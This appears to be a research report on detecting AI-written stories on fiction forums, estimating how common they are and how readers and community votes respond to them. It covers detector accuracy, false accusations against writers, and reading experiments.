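Fast-DetectGPT is fast because the model processes the story only once. An earlier method, DetectGPT, had another model produce many slightly altered versions of the passage and scored each one separately. Neither method needs training on examples of human and machine writing, so a forum could in principle use Fast-DetectGPT on the day a new chatbot appears.

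Very short stories don't contain enough text for the detector to work reliably. If the same averages held for a passage of 100 tokens, the difference would be 20 and the standard deviation 20, for a score of 1. At 1,000 tokens, about the length of an average r/WritingPrompts story, the score would be about 3.2.

The choice of model is also a guess. The companies behind the main chatbots do not give outsiders the full probabilities, so the detector uses a freely available model as a stand-in. Text from a chatbot whose word choices differ from the stand-in's will look less predictable than it should. Posters can lower the score by replacing some words with odder ones, while human authors who use a plain vocabulary or follow genre conventions closely will score higher.

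Fiction seems to be hard for this family of detectors. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) tested Binoculars, which also works from word probabilities without training on examples, on stories by human authors and five recent chatbots. Binoculars had a macro-F1 of 55.9%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for human and AI stories, and each F1 score combines the share of those stories that the detector finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label. Five-sixths of the test stories were AI-written, so a program that called every story AI-written would have scored about 45%, not far below Binoculars.

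### Detectors that learn from examples

Pangram, a commercial detector, uses a neural network trained on large numbers of texts labelled as human or machine. The network learns which patterns separate the two, rather than applying a formula written by its developers. The user gets an estimate of whether a text is machine-written, but no calculation like the one above that a moderator could check by hand.

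In a 2024 technical report, Bradley Emi and Max Spero of Pangram Labs describe how they reduce false positives in their AI-text detector. They train a first version, run it on a large collection of human-written texts, and collect the ones it wrongly flags. For each of these, a language model writes a "mirror", a text of the same kind on the same subject. The developers add both to the training data and train the detector again. Focusing on the human writing that the detector misclassifies suits a forum better than training on random examples, because most stories that a forum checks may be human-written, and each false positive wrongly accuses a writer of using AI.

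Russell and colleagues found that trained classifiers score very highly on stories similar to their training data. ModernBERT, a neural network trained on the team's own collection, reached 99.9% macro-F1. Even a classifier that used little more than word frequencies reached 99.7%.

These scores are probably higher than a forum could expect. The AI stories used for training and testing came from the same five chatbots, each responding to a bare premise, and the human stories came from published anthologies. A forum has amateur authors, chatbots that the classifier wasn't trained on, and people who rewrite half of what the chatbot gave them. Chatbots' habits also change. Russell and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than earlier models, so a classifier that relied on them would need retraining. Detectors also largely fail to identify text from language models tuned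 to imitate a particular author's style.

### Classifying stories by their plots

Because style is easy to change, Russell and colleagues tried to identify AI-written stories by how they are told. They took 10,272 human-written short stories from Books3, a collection of books, and had Google's Gemini infer a writing prompt from each one. Five chatbots then wrote a story for each prompt, apart from 24 refusals. With the human originals, this made six stories per prompt, averaging about 4,750 words.

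To decide what to compare, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 turn all six stories for each of 100 prompts into structured summaries of elements such as plot, characters and time, which removed most of the original wording. The model then compared the summaries and proposed questions that might tell the authors apart, such as how often a story jumps in time or whether the narrator explains its theme. Removing near-duplicates left 304 questions with fixed answers. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered them for every story, and its answers agreed well with those of human checkers on a sample of 240.

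The researchers trained a classifier on the answers for 52,434 stories and tested it on 8,262 others, keeping all versions of a premise in the same set. It scored 93.2% macro-F1 using only the 257 questions that weren't about style, and 96.0% with the style questions added. With only the 30 most dependable narrative questions, it scored 84.8%.

The AI-written stories were tidier and more explicit about their meaning:

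| Feature | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion conveyed mainly through bodily sensation | 81% | 38% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Specific texts or authors named | 24% | 47% |
| Narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

By these figures, one or two signs are only weak evidence that a story is AI-written. Suppose a reader thinks that 10% of a forum's stories are AI-written, then finds one that conveys emotion through tight chests and cold sweats. AI-written stories do this about 2.1 times as often as human ones (81% against 38%), so the reader's estimate for this story should rise to only about 19%. If the story also has no subplots and a narrator who explains the theme, the estimate reaches about 33%, or less if these features tend to occur together, so the author is still probably human. The classifier does better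 because it weighs hundreds of answers at once.

The classifier also still works when only the prose changes. The researchers had Gemini remove clichés, overwritten passages and similar faults from 278 of its own stories, and the classifier's score fell from 95.5% to 93.9%. However, that was a light edit that left the plots alone. The method detects who made the storytelling decisions rather than who wrote the text, so a person who planned a story carefully and had a chatbot write the prose might well pass as human, while a person who wrote every sentence from a chatbot's outline might not.

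The classifier also mistook some human stories for AI-written ones. When the researchers used it to identify which of six authors had written each story, it attributed 46 of the 1,377 human-written stories (3.3%) to Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, and that figure excludes any other misattributions. These were professional stories of several thousand words. The researchers say such detailed questions can't be answered from shorter texts, so a 700-word reply on r/WritingPrompts would probably be harder to classify.

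Pangram Labs, which makes an AI detector, gave the researchers credits for using language models, and their introduction relies on a Pangram count to show that AI fiction is common. They do not report a score for Pangram's detector, so the gift has no obvious bearing on the accuracy figures, but it is relevant to the broader claim that AI fiction is common.

### Writers accused by mistake

Accusations on Archive of Our Own began long before the *Heated Rivalry* document. Around 1 April 2023, authors started receiving comments claiming that their stories came from HoloAI, a text generator. Later versions named other tools and urged readers to scan stories with a detector called Winston AI and expose "cheaters". The Hamden Journal's *Someone keeps accusing fanfiction authors of writing their fic with AI*, a copy of a report in The Verge, describes authors who denied the accusation. Some of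 the comments appeared on stories older than the tools that supposedly wrote them. The archive's operators concluded that the comments were spam, but nobody established who was behind them or why. One writer on Reddit lamented that the first comment they ever received on a story was one of these accusations.

Automated accounts have made this harder to sort out. Fansplaining reports a rise in spam on the archive since mid-2025, including comments programmed to accuse writers of using AI. Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025) describes repetitive, emotionally flat comments that have appeared since April 2024. Writers suspect these are machine-made because they don't mention anything specific in the story. This reasoning can be wrong, since a shy reader may also leave a generic compliment, and readers who judge stories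 the same way run the same risk of error.

The archive's operators have rejected detection as a basis for removing stories. Their 2024 guide to the terms of service, which Fansplaining quotes, argues that a ban on AI-written works would be unenforceable, because neither volunteers nor detection programs can reliably recognise such works, and the programs are prone to false positives. Removing a fan's genuine work by mistake would go against the archive's purpose.

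The claim about software is too sweeping if it covers trained detectors, which do well in matched tests, but the conclusion does not depend on it. The archive holds more than 17 million works. If nearly all of them are human-written, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 170,000, and volunteers would have to hear the appeals. Authors would have little evidence to offer beyond old drafts or a document's editing history, which many hobby writers never keep.

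Detectors may also make more errors with some writers than with others. Fansplaining notes that they are biased against people who are not native English speakers. This is plausible for detectors that rely on word probabilities, because writers with smaller vocabularies tend to choose more common words, which these detectors count as a sign of machine writing. Pangram Labs says its trained detector does not have this bias, but that is a vendor's claim about its own product.

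In a survey of more than 5,000 people by Ellipsus, a writing platform that markets itself as opposed to generative AI, nearly half worried that readers would mistake their work for AI. The respondents were probably more hostile to AI than fan writers in general, so the share among all fan writers may be lower. When an author hides a story or never posts it, the effect on the archive is the same whether the author was accused or only feared being accused. Some readers have responded by looking for stories from before the public release of chatbots, which means fewer readers and votes for people writing now.

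## Who posts AI-written stories and how common they are

No researcher seems to have surveyed people who post AI-written stories, and those who hide their use of AI would have little reason to answer. The evidence about their motives comes from moderators, bloggers and the few writers readers have caught. There is better evidence about how many such stories exist, but little of it comes from story forums.

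### Why people post them

Some posters probably care more about making an account believable than about finding readers. Reddit turns the votes on an account's posts into a public total called karma, and an account with a long history and plenty of karma looks like it belongs to a real person. A personal blog post, datomancer's *how much of reddit is just ai slop* (2025), describes bots that blend in and collect karma until their owners sell them for scams, propaganda or influence campaigns. Some of these bots write original-looking posts for r/AmItheAsshole, where people recount a personal conflict and ask strangers to judge it. The blogger concedes that nobody can be sure why people run these bots.

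Companies have a use for such accounts. 404 Media's *AI is poisoning Reddit to promote products and game Google* describes an entrepreneur who posted screenshots of bot-controlled accounts replying across Reddit, and whose other start-up promised to make the site a steady source of customers. That report covers advertising, not fiction. A story forum would suit someone building up an account, since it supplies the premise and nobody can fact-check an invented story. But the moderators who told Lloyd and colleagues about accounts farming reputation ran many kinds of subreddit, so their experience doesn't show how often this happens on story forums.

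Other posters may want money more directly. Reddit pays some contributors whose posts do well, and video makers read popular Reddit stories aloud over unrelated footage, so a person could profit from a story that took a minute to generate. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI-written stories are posted for either purpose.

Many posters have no commercial motive. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, a study of machine-written text on Reddit, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) attribute early use of AI on r/teenagers partly to curiosity about a new tool, though they did not ask teenagers about their motives. Other posters want help with something they find hard, such as writing in a second language or finding a volunteer to comment on a draft. They often regard the story as their own, and many of their stories are AI-assisted rather than AI-written.

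Many people also generate stories for their own enjoyment. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. More than a third involved fiction, including original stories, roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. A small group of heavy users produced much of it. One person revised the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations. Others spent months asking for variations on one story, apparently because they enjoyed reading each new version.

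WildChat users came through a research website, so they may not be typical of ChatGPT users. Gupta and colleagues don't know how many of these stories were posted online, and many probably never were. But someone who has generated thirty versions of a story can easily paste one into a forum, and can do so repeatedly. The number of AI-written stories on a forum may therefore depend more on a few prolific posters than on how many members have tried a chatbot.

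### Correcting a flagged share

Most estimates of how common AI-written text is start with the share of texts that a detector flags. Prevalence, the true share of stories in a community that are AI-written, can be higher or lower because detectors miss some AI-written stories and wrongly flag some human-written ones.

Let $p$ be the prevalence, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The flagged share $q$ contains AI-written stories that the detector caught and human-written stories that it flagged by mistake:

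$$q = pt + (1-p)f$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 12% of a forum's stories, with a false positive rate of 2% and a true positive rate of 80%. The share of stories that are AI-written is (12 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 12.8%. Out of 1,000 stories, about 128 are AI-written. The detector flags 120 stories, of which about 103 are AI-written and 17 are human-written. It misses about 25 AI-written stories. The flagged share is close to the true share here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

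If a detector flags 12% of stories, the share that are AI-written depends on the detector's error rates. With a 2% false positive rate and a 50% true positive rate, that share would be 20.8%. With a 5% false positive rate and an 80% true positive rate, it would be 9.3%. The false positive rate matters most when AI-written stories are rare, and the true positive rate matters most when they are common.

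The formula fails when a detector can barely tell AI-written stories from human ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. This can happen with fiction. Russell and colleagues cite an experiment in which tuning a model to imitate human style cut the detection rate for creative writing from 97% to 3%. If most posters on a forum used such models, a detector would flag about as many stories as it did before ChatGPT, and no one could calculate from its flags how many of the forum's stories were AI-written.

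### Estimates for Reddit

In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on output from 12 language models and ran it on 982,440 Reddit comments from January 2022 to July 2024. The share flagged as AI-generated rose from 1.31% to 2.45%. La Cava and colleagues cite this as an estimate that about 2.5% of the posts were AI-generated.

The true figure is probably lower. Sun and colleagues also tested the detector on 53,321 human-written Reddit texts and found a false positive rate of 1.70%. They did not publish a true positive rate for Reddit, but the detector was 97.9% accurate on their mixed test set, so 98% is a reasonable guess. Correcting for both rates gives (2.45 − 1.70) ÷ (98 − 1.70), or about 0.8%.

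The detector flagged only about 1.3% of comments in the months before ChatGPT. With a false positive rate of 1.70%, it should have flagged more than that even if every comment was human-written, so its false positive rate for ordinary comments was probably nearer 1.3%. Using that figure raises the estimate for July 2024 to about 1.2%. Both the earlier estimate and this one are calculations made for this report, not findings of the study. If the detector caught only half of the AI-written comments, the estimates would rise to 1.6% and 2.4%.

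The same detector found far more AI text on other sites. It flagged 37% of articles on the blogging site Medium in October 2024. On Quora, it flagged 39% of answers at the peak in August 2023, but only about 20% by the autumn of 2024. The correction hardly changes numbers this large, reducing Medium's to 36.6%. Reddit's low figure is therefore unlikely to be the result of the detector missing all AI text, although casual comments may be harder to classify than articles.

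Sun and colleagues also took 1,000 Medium authors who had published at least ten articles, at least one of them flagged by the detector, and checked the rest of their work. Authors with 1,000 followers or fewer had the highest average share of flagged articles, at 54%. The detector's training data included human writing polished by a model, so this figure includes AI-assisted articles as well as AI-written ones.

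### What *Machines in the Crowd?* measured

La Cava and colleagues collected everything posted from January 2022 to December 2024 in 51 subreddits. They chose these from the 1,000 with the most subscribers, covering functions such as information seeking, social support and political discussion. To detect AI-written text, they used Fast-DetectGPT, which works from word probabilities.

To limit false positives, they ignored texts under 250 tokens (roughly 190 words) and counted a text as machine-written only if the detector's estimated probability was at least 0.99. The length rule left about 9 million comments, a quarter of the total, and 2.1 million submissions (the posts that start a thread), roughly half of the total.

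By this measure, machine-written text was rare in most communities and months, with occasional peaks. These were the highest monthly shares of comments in each type of community:

| Type of community | Subreddit | Peak share | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | r/teenagers | 8.46% | February 2023 |
| Social support | r/malefashionadvice | 7.69% | July 2023 |
| Information seeking | r/askscience | 6.33% | July 2023 |
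| Chit-chat | r/funny | 3.13% | May 2023 |
| Discussion | r/politics | 1.28% | September 2023 |

The study's headline figure of "up to 9%" comes from r/teenagers, and it is the least convincing of these peaks. The detector flagged comments on that forum as machine-written even before ChatGPT. When the researchers read some, they found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attribute to older text generators. Teenagers pasting the same phrase repeatedly would be a simpler explanation. Repetition makes each word highly predictable, and this sort of detector is likely to flag predictable text.

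The highest peak among submissions, 7.53% on r/socialism in the last quarter of 2022, is also doubtful. ChatGPT was available for only 32 of that quarter's 92 days. If all the flagged submissions were machine-written and posted after its release, and members posted at a steady rate, more than a fifth of submissions in those 32 days would have been machine-written. At least some of the flagged submissions seem more likely to be false positives.

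La Cava and colleagues say their method can't establish the exact prevalence. Their estimate doubled when they lowered the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95, which they take as a sign that actual use is broader than their figures suggest. It may be, but a lower threshold also lets in more human-written text. Without the false positive rate at each threshold, the doubling doesn't show how much of the increase is real. The forums' texts from before ChatGPT, which the study already includes, could supply that rate.

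The detector may also miss a lot of AI-written text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) scored 223,775 comments from 149 communities and found that Fast-DetectGPT could reliably identify comments from only one model, GPT-4o. La Cava and colleagues used longer comments, which are easier to classify, but the detector could still have missed posters who used other models.

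The 2026 researchers also found no sign that machine-written comments had increased faster in information-seeking communities than in comparison communities. For posts, their central estimate of the extra increase was below 5.1%, but the margin of error extended above that figure. Neither result shows how common machine-written text is, because an equal increase in both groups would cancel out.

### A small share of users

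La Cava and colleagues found that about 2% of active users posted all the comments the detector identified as machine-written. They left out anyone who had posted only once. After the first wave of adoption, about 20% of these users' comments were machine-written, and the share ranged from 10% to 40% over the whole period.

This looks more like people who sometimes use a chatbot than automated accounts, since a model should write nearly all of an automated account's text. But the detector's threshold is so strict that it could easily flag only a fifth of what an automated account posts. The 2% of users account for all of the flagged comments by definition, because they are the users with at least one flagged comment.

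If story forums follow the same pattern, most AI-written stories will come from a small number of accounts. A hundred AI-written stories contaminate a dataset equally whether one person or a hundred people posted them, but a single prolific poster is much easier to find.

### How close the study comes to fiction

None of the 51 subreddits is a fiction forum. The closest in subject are r/writing, where people discuss the craft, and r/books. Forums for personal anecdotes may be a better guide to fiction forums, because their posts are long first-person narratives that readers can't verify. They include r/tifu (where people confess to a recent blunder), r/offmychest and r/AITAH (a counterpart of r/AmItheAsshole). The AI-written share of submissions to r/tifu peaked at 4.16% in the second quarter of 2024.

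According to the study's abstract, machine-written text is more prevalent in technical and social support communities, and the anecdote forums belong to the latter category. The study's totals support this only for the technical communities. Information-seeking subreddits supplied 18% of the comments analysed and 30% of those flagged. Social support subreddits supplied half of the comments but only 27% of those flagged, and 81% of the submissions but only 71% of those flagged. The shares of the totals are calculated here from the study's counts. So the forums most like fiction had less flagged text than their size would predict, at least up to 2024.

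### A vendor's figures for r/nosleep

The only count from a story forum among these estimates comes from Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector. In *174% Increase in AI Content in Popular Writing Subreddits*, the company describes running the detector on samples of posts of at least 100 words from the horror forum r/nosleep and from r/Fantasy, where people mostly discuss fantasy books. These are the shares it classed as AI content:

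| Year | r/nosleep | r/Fantasy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 2021 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2022 | about 8–9% | 2.4% |
| 2023 | 15.09% | 1.1% |
| 2024 (part) | 41.39% | 10.9% |

The 2022 figure for r/nosleep is an inference. Originality.ai gives only a "6% increase" for 2022 and 7% for 2023, which fit its other figures if they mean percentage points. The 174% in the title is the relative rise from 15.09% in 2023 to 41.39% in part of 2024. Originality.ai acknowledges that it had little data for 2024, and it gives no sample sizes for any year.

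Almost nobody posted chatbot stories to r/nosleep in 2020, 2021 or the first eleven months of 2022, so the stories the detector flagged in those periods are essentially false positives. It flagged 4.2% of stories in 2020 and 2.7% in 2021. If it really flagged 8–9% in 2022, its error rate on this forum may have tripled within a year. One possible reason is that the samples are small, so the yearly figures vary by chance.

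The company does not report a true positive rate for these stories. If the rate is 80%, the corrected prevalence for 2023 is 14% to 16% using the false positive rates from 2020 and 2021, and about 9% using a false positive rate of 8.5%, which is in the middle of the range for 2022. The same calculations give 46% to 50% for 2024. The 2024 estimate is less sensitive to the false positive rate, but it depends heavily on a sample of unknown size.

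The figures for popular posts are harder to believe. The detector gave an AI score of 50% or higher to 42% of the week's top posts and 30% of the top posts of all time. The forum had been collecting votes for more than a decade before ChatGPT, so many of its all-time top posts probably predate it. If 90% of them do, to take an illustrative figure, the detector wrongly flagged at least 20 of every 90 older posts, a false positive rate of at least 22%. That minimum assumes every newer post was AI-written and flagged. Polished, suspenseful horror may resemble chatbot prose more than an average post does.

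Originality.ai could settle this by publishing the date and score of each post. Its figures suggest that AI-written stories became more common on r/nosleep after 2022, which is unsurprising, but they are too unreliable to use as an estimate of how common those stories are on the forum. The company also has an interest in showing that AI writing is widespread, and the page's introduction is advertising copy for an unrelated text-comparison tool, which suggests careless editing.

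### The wider web and self-published novels

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common AI writing is on ordinary web pages, using 5.1 million pages dated January 2019 to August 2026 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. An estimated 24% or so of August 2026 pages with a reasonable amount of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing. Among English-only pages, the estimate was 33%.

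Their statistical model extends the correction above by combining two detectors and letting the error rates vary with features such as a page's language, length and type of site. The researchers estimated false positives from pages archived before 2022. They had set the main detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on a standard collection of human writing, but the rate on old English-only web pages was 4.5%. Anyone estimating prevalence on a story forum should therefore measure errors on that forum's own old stories instead of relying on a vendor's published rate.

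The true positive rate was also hard to measure. The main detector appeared to catch 90% of fully AI-generated English text, but only about 73% once the researchers excluded test material related to its training data. Using the higher rate would have made their prevalence estimate roughly a fifth too low.

The 24% does not apply to Reddit. The archive lacks many social media platforms, and the researchers say their estimates do not apply to such sites. Prevalence in the archive rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The Reddit prevalence figures above all end in 2024, so they would miss a similar acceleration on forums.

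A web page from 2015 also still counts towards the total in 2026, so the AI-written share of newly published pages must be higher than 24%, or the overall share could not be rising so fast. Large fiction archives accumulate in the same way. Most stories on Archive of Our Own could be human-written even if a substantial share of this month's additions were not, so the share of AI-written stories in a dataset depends on the dates it covers.

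Pangram checked 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon, in a count that Russell and colleagues rely on, and flagged nearly 20% as largely AI-generated. That share was up 41% in a year, which implies about 14% the year before. Pangram's software rarely flags human writing by mistake on at least some kinds of text. Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial version on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. If it does as well on novels, nearly all of the flagged books probably are largely AI-written, and the true share could be higher than 20% because the software will miss some. But novels earn royalties, so they attract people who would have no reason to post a free story to r/HFY.

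### The missing counts

A short search of research papers found no count of AI-written stories on r/WritingPrompts or Archive of Our Own, and none of the studies above covers r/HFY or Royal Road. The 38 works listed in the June 2026 document about Claude's hidden label don't show how common AI-written stories are, because the label disappears easily and the list doesn't include the total number of works checked.

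Around 1% of Reddit comments were machine-written in mid-2024, while about half of the stories sent to Clarkesworld that June were. The share should be well below Clarkesworld's on a forum that offers votes rather than money, but above the Reddit average where a chatbot can produce a complete entry in a minute. For r/WritingPrompts in 2026, anything from a few percent to a quarter would be consistent with this evidence, but that range is a guess. Running a few thousand stories from before and after ChatGPT through one well-tested detector would be enough to produce an estimate.

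## How AI-written stories fare in community votes

The effect of AI-written stories on vote data depends on their Scores as well as their number. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Scores for AI-written and human-written stories on a fiction forum. The best substitutes are a study of votes in other Reddit communities and a set of experiments in which people read short fiction.

### Votes on machine-written text across Reddit

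La Cava and colleagues searched 51 large subreddits for machine-written text and compared its Scores with those of human-written comments. They made each comparison within one subreddit and one month, using the 102 subreddit-months that had at least 50 comments flagged as machine-written and 50 human-written ones. For each subreddit-month, they drew 1,000 random samples of human-written comments, each the same size as the flagged set, and compared each sample with the flagged set using a Mann–Whitney U test. The test ranks all the Scores together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. They counted a subreddit-month as different only if more than half of its 1,000 tests were significant at the 5% level.

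Only 26 of the 102 met that standard. The machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of those 26, with r/worldnews in June 2023 the exception. The other 76 showed no consistent difference, though a set of 50 comments is too small to reveal a modest difference.

To measure the size of the differences, the researchers used Cliff's delta. It compares every machine-written comment with every human-written one and subtracts the share of comparisons the human comment wins from the share the machine comment wins:

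$$\delta = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[m_i > h_j] - \mathbb{1}[h_j > m_i]\Big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of comments in each group, $m_i$ and $h_j$ are the Scores of one machine-written and one human-written comment, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose two machine-written comments have Scores of 5 and 12, and two human-written ones have 1 and 8. The machine-written comments score higher in three of the four comparisons and lower in one, so δ is (3 − 1) ÷ 4, or 0.5. A δ of 1 would mean that every machine-written comment outscored every human-written one, and 0 would mean that each group outscored the other equally often.

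| Subreddit | Months with a consistent difference | Average δ |
|---|---|---|
| r/relationship_advice | 10 | +0.28 |
| r/teenagers | 7 | +0.20 |
| r/technology | 3 | +0.27 |
| r/politics | 2 | +0.30 |
| r/explainlikeimfive | 1 | +0.17 |
| r/worldnews | 1 | −0.28 |

These rows add up to 24 months, and the researchers do not explain the other two. If no Scores were tied, a δ of 0.28 would mean a randomly chosen machine-written comment beat a randomly chosen human-written one 64% of the time. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, the machine-written comment would win 54% of the time and lose 26%.

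The true differences are probably smaller than reported. The researchers calculated δ only from samples that produced a significant result, which leaves out those where the gap happened to be narrow. The r/teenagers cases also start in April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT's release, and much of the flagged text there was probably repetitive human posting. Without that forum, 17 months remain, ten of them from a single advice forum.

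Another problem is that the flagged comments were on average 27% to 65% longer than the human-written ones, depending on the type of community, and readers may reward a long answer for its apparent effort. The researchers call their matching weak, because two comments from the same subreddit and month can differ in topic and in how well known the author is. They can also differ in how early they appeared in a busy thread, which strongly affects the Score.

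The results for submissions lean the other way. Of the 14 subreddit-quarters with a consistent difference, eight went against machine-written text: four in r/CryptoCurrency, two in r/writing, and one each in r/tifu and r/changemyview. The six in its favour came from r/AITAH and r/offmychest. La Cava and colleagues suggest that readers examine submissions more closely than comments and punish submissions that seem inauthentic.

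Because of this split, the same story might fare differently on r/WritingPrompts, where stories are comments, than on r/nosleep or r/HFY, where they are submissions. Machine-written text did better in six of the seven quarters from r/AITAH, r/offmychest and r/tifu, where people tell stories about themselves. It did worse in both quarters from r/writing, where the readers are mostly writers, with an average δ of −0.25. Fourteen cases are too few to be conclusive, but the experiments on fiction found a similar divide between writers and other readers.

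### Reading experiments

Deena Skolnick Weisberg, a researcher at Villanova University, led a study of 1,682 adults, each of whom read one of six short stories. Human authors wrote three and ChatGPT wrote the other three on similar themes, according to Infobae's *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos* (2026). The researchers told each participant, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written the story. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher in quality and 8% more engaging, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Weisberg thinks readers found them easier to follow. With three stories of each kind, the result depends heavily on which human stories the researchers picked.

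The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a test more like a forum vote. He put eight fantasy stories of about 350 words on his blog, four AI-written and four by well-known authors, and asked visitors to rate each one and guess whether a person or an AI wrote it. The 964 people who voted could not reliably tell the two kinds apart and preferred the AI-written ones, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. As on a forum, the voters were fantasy readers who had chosen to take part. But they knew that some of the stories were AI-written, which most forum readers aren't thinking about when they vote.

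In a third experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI passages with the work of trained writers. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, nearly all of them studying for or holding a Master of Fine Arts. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then saw unlabelled pairs of one human and one AI passage and chose the better one. The writers never judged their own work.

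The researchers also tested a version of ChatGPT after fine-tuning, which means further training, in this case on one author's complete works. This is how often readers chose the AI passage as the better written:

| Judges | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

The fine-tuned figures are the researchers' own estimates. The other two are calculated here from their odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they are. The published ratio of 5.42 for general readers compares the odds of choosing the AI passage (70 to 30) with the odds of choosing the human one (30 to 70), so it reflects a 70% preference for the AI passage. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report from the same experiment that trained writers preferred the human passage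 in 82.7% of cases when the AI had only instructions. The 73% implied here also favors the human passage, but by a smaller margin, perhaps because they counted cases differently.

When explaining their choices, general readers mostly praised flow and clarity, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and how a passage conveyed a character's inner life. General readers also agreed with one another about quality only slightly more than chance would predict, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained writers scored 0.41.

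With agreement this weak, a small group of voters would often get a different result from a large one. If each voter independently had a 57% chance of preferring the AI-written story, then with ten voters that story would win about 56% of the time and tie another 22%, and with a hundred voters it would win about 90% of the time. This calculation is only illustrative, since forum readers don't vote on pairs. On a prompt with few readers, chance could easily hide a small average preference for AI prose.

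Most people who post on r/WritingPrompts are less skilled than these 28 writers, so an AI-written story faces easier competition there. But the passages were shorter than an average forum story, and language models of that generation had trouble holding a long narrative together, which could put them at a disadvantage on the forum. None of this evidence covers a fifty-chapter serial on Royal Road. The tested models are also old. Stories posted in early 2023 came from weaker models, and stories posted now can come from much stronger ones, so the votes may have changed direction over the years a dataset covers.

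### How an AI label changes ratings

Lawrence's readers and the general readers in the Chakrabarty experiment preferred AI prose when it was unlabeled, while the trained writers preferred it only when it came from a fine-tuned model. Labels reduce that advantage and sometimes remove it. Every story in Weisberg's study had a label, and readers rated the ChatGPT stories a further 3% higher when they believed a person had written them, according to Il Foglio.

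In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how readers choose between human and GPT-4 writing, and how authorship labels change their choices. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull incident on a bus in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people chose which version better matched the intended style. They chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with swapped labels. Readers judged style rather than enjoyment, but the 13.7-point gap between the two labelled conditions comes entirely from what they believed about the author.

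In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans describe 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Participants in each comparison read the same text, and only the information about its author varied. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average when participants believed that AI was involved, according to the University of Michigan's business school. The penalty also applied to writing that a person had produced with a model's help, and it persisted despite several attempts to reduce it. Authors who disclose that a story is AI-assisted can therefore expect lower ratings.

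The evidence that disclosure lowers ratings is weaker for short stories. In earlier experiments, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found that disclosure had no meaningful effect on their ratings. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, also found no reliable penalty. They showed 254 people one of two 200-word stories by Claude, credited to a human writer, credited to Claude, or with no author line. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name.

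That is consistent with the larger study. The gap between 4.72 and 4.52 is about 4%, close to the 6.2% that Raj and colleagues found, and Todasco and Cesare say their sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. The unlabelled stories did worst, which is more surprising. This may be chance, or readers may prefer stories with a named author.

Participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, but the name made no difference among those who liked AI. A forum's response to a story disclosed as AI-written therefore depends on who its members are, and a community that has voted for a ban has probably attracted people who dislike AI.

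Genre may matter too. According to a later paper by Appel, Malecki and colleagues, Messingschlager and Appel found in 2024 that an AI label made readers less absorbed in stories set in the present day, and that the effect was smaller for science fiction. If that holds on forums, admitting AI use would hurt an author more on r/nosleep, where readers treat every story as true, than on r/HFY.

### From ratings to Scores

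Every participant in these experiments had to give an answer. On a forum, most readers don't vote, and people who are angry about AI are more likely than others to do so. In an invented example, 1,000 people read a human-written story, and 100 upvote it and 20 downvote it, for a Score of 80. Another 1,000 people read an AI-written story and like it a little better, giving it 108 upvotes and 20 downvotes, for a Score of 88. If 30 of the readers who would not otherwise have voted decide that it is AI-written and downvote it, its Score falls to 58. In this way, 3% of readers could outweigh a preference held by everyone else.

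Readers can't reliably tell which stories are AI-written, however. Weisberg's team gave another 905 adults two stories on the same theme, one written by a person and one by AI, and asked who had written them. Guessing would give 50% correct answers. In one experiment participants were right about 40% of the time, so most took the AI-written story for the human one, and in the other they were right 52% of the time. Participants who knew AI systems well did better, but those who said they were experienced fiction readers did not. Some downvotes meant for AI-written stories will therefore go to human-written ones.

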